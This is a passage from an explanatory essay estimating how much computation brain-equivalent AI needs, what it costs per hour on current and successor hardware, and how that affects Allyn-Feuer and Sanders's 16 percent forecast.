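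Carlsmith illustrates this with the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, playing the video game Donkey Kong. To play "the way the chip does", a computer might have to imitate every transistor, every logic gate, or only the larger units that add and compare numbers. Each choice requires a different number of FLOP/s, though the game looks the same. Similarly, the number of FLOP/s needed to copy a brain depends on which of its details the copy has to reproduce.

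An employer who wants the work done doesn't care about those details. Carlsmith compares the brain to an old steel bridge. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks could do the job of the steel, but a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, if Carlsmith's estimates are right, that much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, but the minimum could be much lower.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that AI might need much less computation than a brain. An AI that answers telephones doesn't need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes, and it can do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors instead of billions of neurons. It can also learn from text, which people have already condensed from raw experience. But the first version of anything tends to be inefficient, and engineers still can't match muscles or photosynthesis. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore treat the amount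 of computation AI would need as almost completely unknown.

Counting FLOP also leaves out the cost of moving data, which matters most for emulation. *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, assumes 86 billion neurons that each fire once a second and connect to 7,000 others. If a computer reads and writes 8 bytes for every connection a spike reaches, it has to move

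86 billion × 1 × 7,000 × 8 ≈ 4.8e15 bytes a second.

A B300 can read 8e12 bytes a second from its main memory, so the job would take 600 of them, which would rent for about $4,300 an hour. A neuron's connections are scattered across the memory, and *The Dimensionality Gap* estimates that GPUs achieve only 1 to 10 percent of their peak speed on data scattered this way. At those speeds, the rent would be $43,000 to $430,000 an hour. The arithmetic, which the preprint puts at about 1e14 operations a second, would cost less than 30 cents an hour.

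The preprint's best-known figure, 6 megawatts for a silicon emulation, is the top of a range that starts at 60 kilowatts. It also relies on the mistaken assumption that an H100 performs 1e13 16-bit operations a second. The chip's peak is about 100 times higher, and at that peak the arithmetic would take about 70 watts instead of 6 kilowatts. The preprint's argument about memory is stronger. At 5 picojoules a bit, moving 4.8e15 bytes a second takes about 190 kilowatts, roughly 10,000 times the power of a brain. Even so, 190 kilowatts costs only $16 an hour and 6 megawatts costs $500, both much less than the rent for the chips.

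A successor that only made arithmetic more efficient would therefore barely help an emulation. Analog memory arrays, which multiply where they store the weights, would help more. The preprint proposes a machine, so far unbuilt, made of stacked neuromorphic chips connected by light. Its target is at most 500 watts for a billion neurons, about 1 percent of the number in a human brain.

Software that only matches the brain's work can avoid much of this traffic by sharing each weight among many copies of a model. Cannell estimates that each brain-sized agent would need about one GPU, which would cost $7.19 an hour at the B300's rental price. Paul Christiano gave Carlsmith another rough estimate, that the brain sends only about 1e11 bytes a second between nearby neurons. This is almost 50,000 times less than the preprint's figure because it counts only the signals, while the preprint counts the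 weights and other values a computer must fetch to process them.

### The hourly cost in 2023 and 2026

On the H100 figures of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, a dollar an hour rents 4e14 FLOP/s at 8 bits, so

cost per hour = FLOP/s required / 4e14.

For late 2026, the table uses the B300's rent of $7.19 and the illustrative rate of 2.5e15 useful FLOP/s, half the chip's 8-bit peak. The last column shows what an owner would pay for the hardware at $2 to $4 an hour per chip, plus electricity, excluding buildings and staff.

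| Requirement | H100, 2023 | Of which electricity | B300, November 2026 rent | B300, owner's hardware and electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 FLOP/s | $0.03 | $0.001 | $0.03 | $0.01–0.02 |
| 1e15 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $2.88 | $0.88–1.68 |
| 1e17 | $250 | $10 | $288 | $88–168 |
| 1e20 | $250,000 | $10,000 | $288,000 | $88,000–168,000 |
| 1e21 | $2.5 million | $100,000 | $2.9 million | $0.9–1.7 million |

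Renters now pay about as much as the 2023 column shows because of the chip shortage. That column assumes a discount for very large buyers, so a buyer without the discount pays less now than in 2023.

The disagreement over how much computation it takes to match the brain matters far more than any of these price differences. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, an hour of brain-scale computation already costs less than many people earn in an hour, but at the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range, running a single artificial worker would take a million H100s and 1.4 gigawatts.

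They count computation as cheap if it costs no more than $25 an hour, a threshold they chose because it is more than about 90 percent of the world's workers earn. At 2023 prices, $25 an hour rents 1e16 FLOP/s. If brain-scale computation requires less than that, it is already cheap enough, but if it requires 1e20 FLOP/s, the cost has to fall at least 10,000-fold.

### What each successor would save

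An H100 costs $2.40 an hour for hardware, buildings and staff, plus 10 cents an hour for electricity. The next table shows the effect of changing each amount separately. The gains are those of the devices described earlier, and most come from developers' projections. Each row is calculated as if the device could do all of the work.

| Change | Everything but electricity, per 1e15 FLOP/s | Electricity | Total for 1e15 | Total for 1e20 |
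|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2023 | $2.40 | $0.10 | $2.50 | $250,000 |
| Transistors at the CMOS energy ceiling (200× less energy) | $2.40 | $0.0005 | $2.40 | $240,000 |
| Other costs 100× lower, same energy | $0.024 | $0.10 | $0.12 | $12,400 |
| Both of these | $0.024 | $0.0005 | $0.025 | $2,450 |
| Tunnel transistor, half the energy | $2.40 | $0.05 | $2.45 | $245,000 |
| Reversible chip with Ice River's saving and clock speed | $8.40 | $0.07 | $8.47 | $847,000 |
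| Superconducting chip, 25× performance per watt | $2.40 | $0.004 | $2.40 | $240,000 |
| Spiking chip with Loihi 2's efficiency | $2.40 | $0.02 | $2.42 | $242,000 |
| Optical chip with the T100's projected gains over Rubin | $0.18 | $0.003–0.008 | $0.19 | $19,000 |
| Hypothetical device, 100,000× better on both | $0.00002 | $0.000001 | $0.00003 | $2.50 |

The optical chip is the only real candidate in the table that saves much money, because it is the only one whose developer projects far more computation from each chip. Its estimate assumes that a T100 would sell for the same price as a Rubin and work at full speed. It also compares 4-bit operations, which may not be precise enough for every model. The reversible chip looks worst because its cost in the table includes 3.5 complete accelerators instead of only the extra silicon.

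Some successors don't fit in the table. Probabilistic samplers and living neurons don't perform FLOP. Running 1e15 operations a second on a quantum computer would cost $36 trillion an hour at 1e5 logical gates per dollar, even if one gate did the work of a whole FLOP.

A successor also has to reduce the cost of both hardware and electricity. If a device made everything except electricity 100,000 times cheaper, 1e20 FLOP/s would still cost $10,000 an hour. Even transistors at the ceiling on their energy efficiency would use about $50 of electricity an hour, so free chips would probably not be enough if AI needs as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to the brain. The case for a new substrate would then be very strong, but there would be no need for one if 1e15 FLOP/s is enough.

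A successor to the transistor matters only if brain-scale computation requires too many FLOP/s for improved chips but an amount within reach of the new device. If chips improve a hundredfold and the successor offers a thousandfold gain, that range is 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP/s.

### Where the 16 percent comes from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 16 percent chance that human-level AI will run for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They consider ten possible computing requirements, from 1e16 FLOP/s or less to 1e25 or more, each ten times the one before, and give each a 10 percent chance. They then assign probabilities to possible improvements in computation per dollar. The following table reconstructs the result.

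| Gain over 2023 | Probability | Requirements that cost under $25 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| 10× | 50% | 1 of 10 | 5.0% |
| 100× | 40% | 2 of 10 | 8.0% |
| 1,000× | 6% | 3 of 10 | 1.8% |
| 10,000× or more | 2% | 4 of 10 | 0.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 15.6% |

Each tenfold gain makes one more of the ten requirements affordable, which adds 10 percentage points to the chance. A successor that was certain to arrive and to bring a 100,000-fold gain would make five of them affordable, raising the chance to 50 percent. The other five requirements are 1e21 or higher and would remain unaffordable.

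If the successor has only a 10 percent chance of arriving, the result is

0.9 × 15.6 + 0.1 × 50 = 19 percent.

This is simple arithmetic on their table, not their forecast. They give a successor a 0.3 percent chance, which would raise the total by about a tenth of a percentage point even if every such device brought the full 100,000-fold gain. A device that always beat transistors by a factor of ten would add 10 points if it were certain to arrive and 1 point if it had a 10 percent chance.

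The table is so coarse that its rounding affects the total more than a 10 percent chance of a successor does. For each possible gain, one requirement costs exactly $25, and the total of 16 percent counts these cases as too expensive. Counting them as cheap enough would raise the total to 26 percent. Each requirement in the table stands for a range, and about half of the range around each $25 case would cost less than $25, so 21 percent is probably a better estimate.

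The $25 must also cover training and, for physical jobs, a robot. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest about $8 an hour for running the AI. Lowering the limit to $8 would not change the table because its entries jump from $2.50 to $25.

If their estimate of the brain's computation is right, training would be a serious obstacle. They expect it to take 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP, which would have cost between $700 billion and $70 quadrillion in 2023. The low end, 1e30 FLOP, is 30 years of experience at 1e21 FLOP/s. At 1e15 FLOP/s, 30 years would take about 1e24 FLOP, or $660,000 at 2023 prices. A cheaper substrate would lower the price of training and running an AI by the same factor if it could do both. Analog memories that wear out when rewritten often could not.

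Spreading the probability evenly over ten orders of magnitude reflects ignorance about the requirement, and under that assumption a successor has only a limited role. The next table repeats the calculation with narrower estimates of the requirement, using the same chances for chips and the same rule that exactly $25 is too expensive. In the row based on Carlsmith, there is a 50 percent chance that 1e15 is enough and a 10 percent chance that the requirement exceeds 1e21, with the remaining 40 percent spread evenly over the six steps from 1e16 to 1e21.

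| Requirement | Chips alone | Certain 100,000× successor | 10% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten even steps, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 16% | 50% | 19% |
| Carlsmith's two probabilities | 60% | 83% | 63% |
| Even steps from 1e13 to 1e17 | 89% | 100% | 90% |
| Even steps from 1e17 to 1e20 | 15% | 100% | 23% |
| 1e20 or 1e21, equally likely | 0% | 50% | 5% |

The prospect of a successor matters little if the estimates around 1e15 are right, because chips will probably be cheap enough without one. It matters most if the requirement is between 1e17 and 1e20. A 10 percent chance of a successor then adds more than eight percentage points, over half of what transistors provide by themselves. Changing only the estimate of the requirement, from the first row to the second, adds 44 points without any new device.

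Cheap computation is also only one of ten conditions that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set for AI that transforms the economy by 2043. They estimate a 0.4 percent chance that all ten will be met. Raising their estimate for cheap computation from 16 to 50 percent would increase that chance to about 1.2 percent, if nothing else changed.

### What present AI suggests about the requirement

Existing AI models provide some evidence that doesn't depend on neuroscience. A language model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), because it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. At 100 tokens a second, that is 1.4e13 FLOP/s, which would cost about 4 cents an hour at the 2023 price. If such a model can do a job as well as a person, the job doesn't need 1e20 FLOP/s, even if the person's brain uses that much.

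Moving data makes the real cost higher. At 8 bits per weight, the model has to read 70 gigabytes for every token, or 7 terabytes a second at 100 tokens a second. That is nearly all of a B300's memory bandwidth, so a customer who used the chip alone would pay $7.19 an hour. If each read of the weights served 50 customers, each would pay about 14 cents an hour. An AI agent that ran 100 such streams at once, to try different approaches and check its own work, would cost $14 an hour. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a system can use a lot of computation and still cost less than $25 an hour.

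Cheap computation is of little use if the work is unreliable. Suppose an attempt at a task costs $2 in computation and succeeds half the time, and a person paid $60 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each result. Each success then costs (2 + 15)/0.5 = $34. If computation became 100,000 times cheaper, each success would still cost about $30. A new substrate would help much here only if the cheaper computation made the AI more reliable, for example by making a larger model affordable, or more attempts that software could check automatically.

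Success at some tasks does not show how much computation the remaining ones need. Benchmarks designed to measure economically valuable work still provide little evidence. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted a single scale of capability to 4,605 benchmark scores, but could use results from only eleven models on GDPval and twelve on the Remote Labor Index, two such benchmarks.

Zhu combined this scale with 21,024 list prices to measure how fast AI has become cheaper. The prices of individual models, followed from month to month, fell by only 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At a constant level of capability, the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. Developers rarely cut the prices of old models and instead released better ones at similar prices. There was no measurable fall between January and July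 2026.

Other studies report much faster declines. Zhu cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025, not the quantum computing study), who found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen by a factor of about thirteen each year since 2023. These studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed standard, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. The periods also differ.

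Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, which is the price closest to what an employer would pay. This is weak evidence against the thirteenfold estimate, because Zhu's token counts for each model come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data include just 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman list as the cheapest for some level of performance.

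If the faster estimates are right, most of the savings come from needing less computation. Epoch AI found that buyers got 49 percent more chip performance per dollar each year until the end of 2025. Dividing a five- to tenfold yearly fall in price by 1.49 leaves a yearly factor of 3.4 to 6.7 for better software, smaller models and lower profit margins. At that pace, the price of a fixed level of performance would fall another 100,000-fold in six to nine years with no improvement in hardware. If the price fell by 40 percent a year, the rate Zhu measured, the same drop would take about 23 years, even with hardware gains included.

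Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect software to be the main route. They are at least 99 percent sure that if AI matches human costs by 2043, it will be because it needs far less computation than they attribute to the brain. But the rapid price declines are for abilities that AI already has, so they don't show how much computation the first system able to do nearly all human work will need, or what it will cost. The average list price of the models in Zhu's data rose by about 7 percent a year, so buyers of new models got more capability per token but not cheaper tokens.
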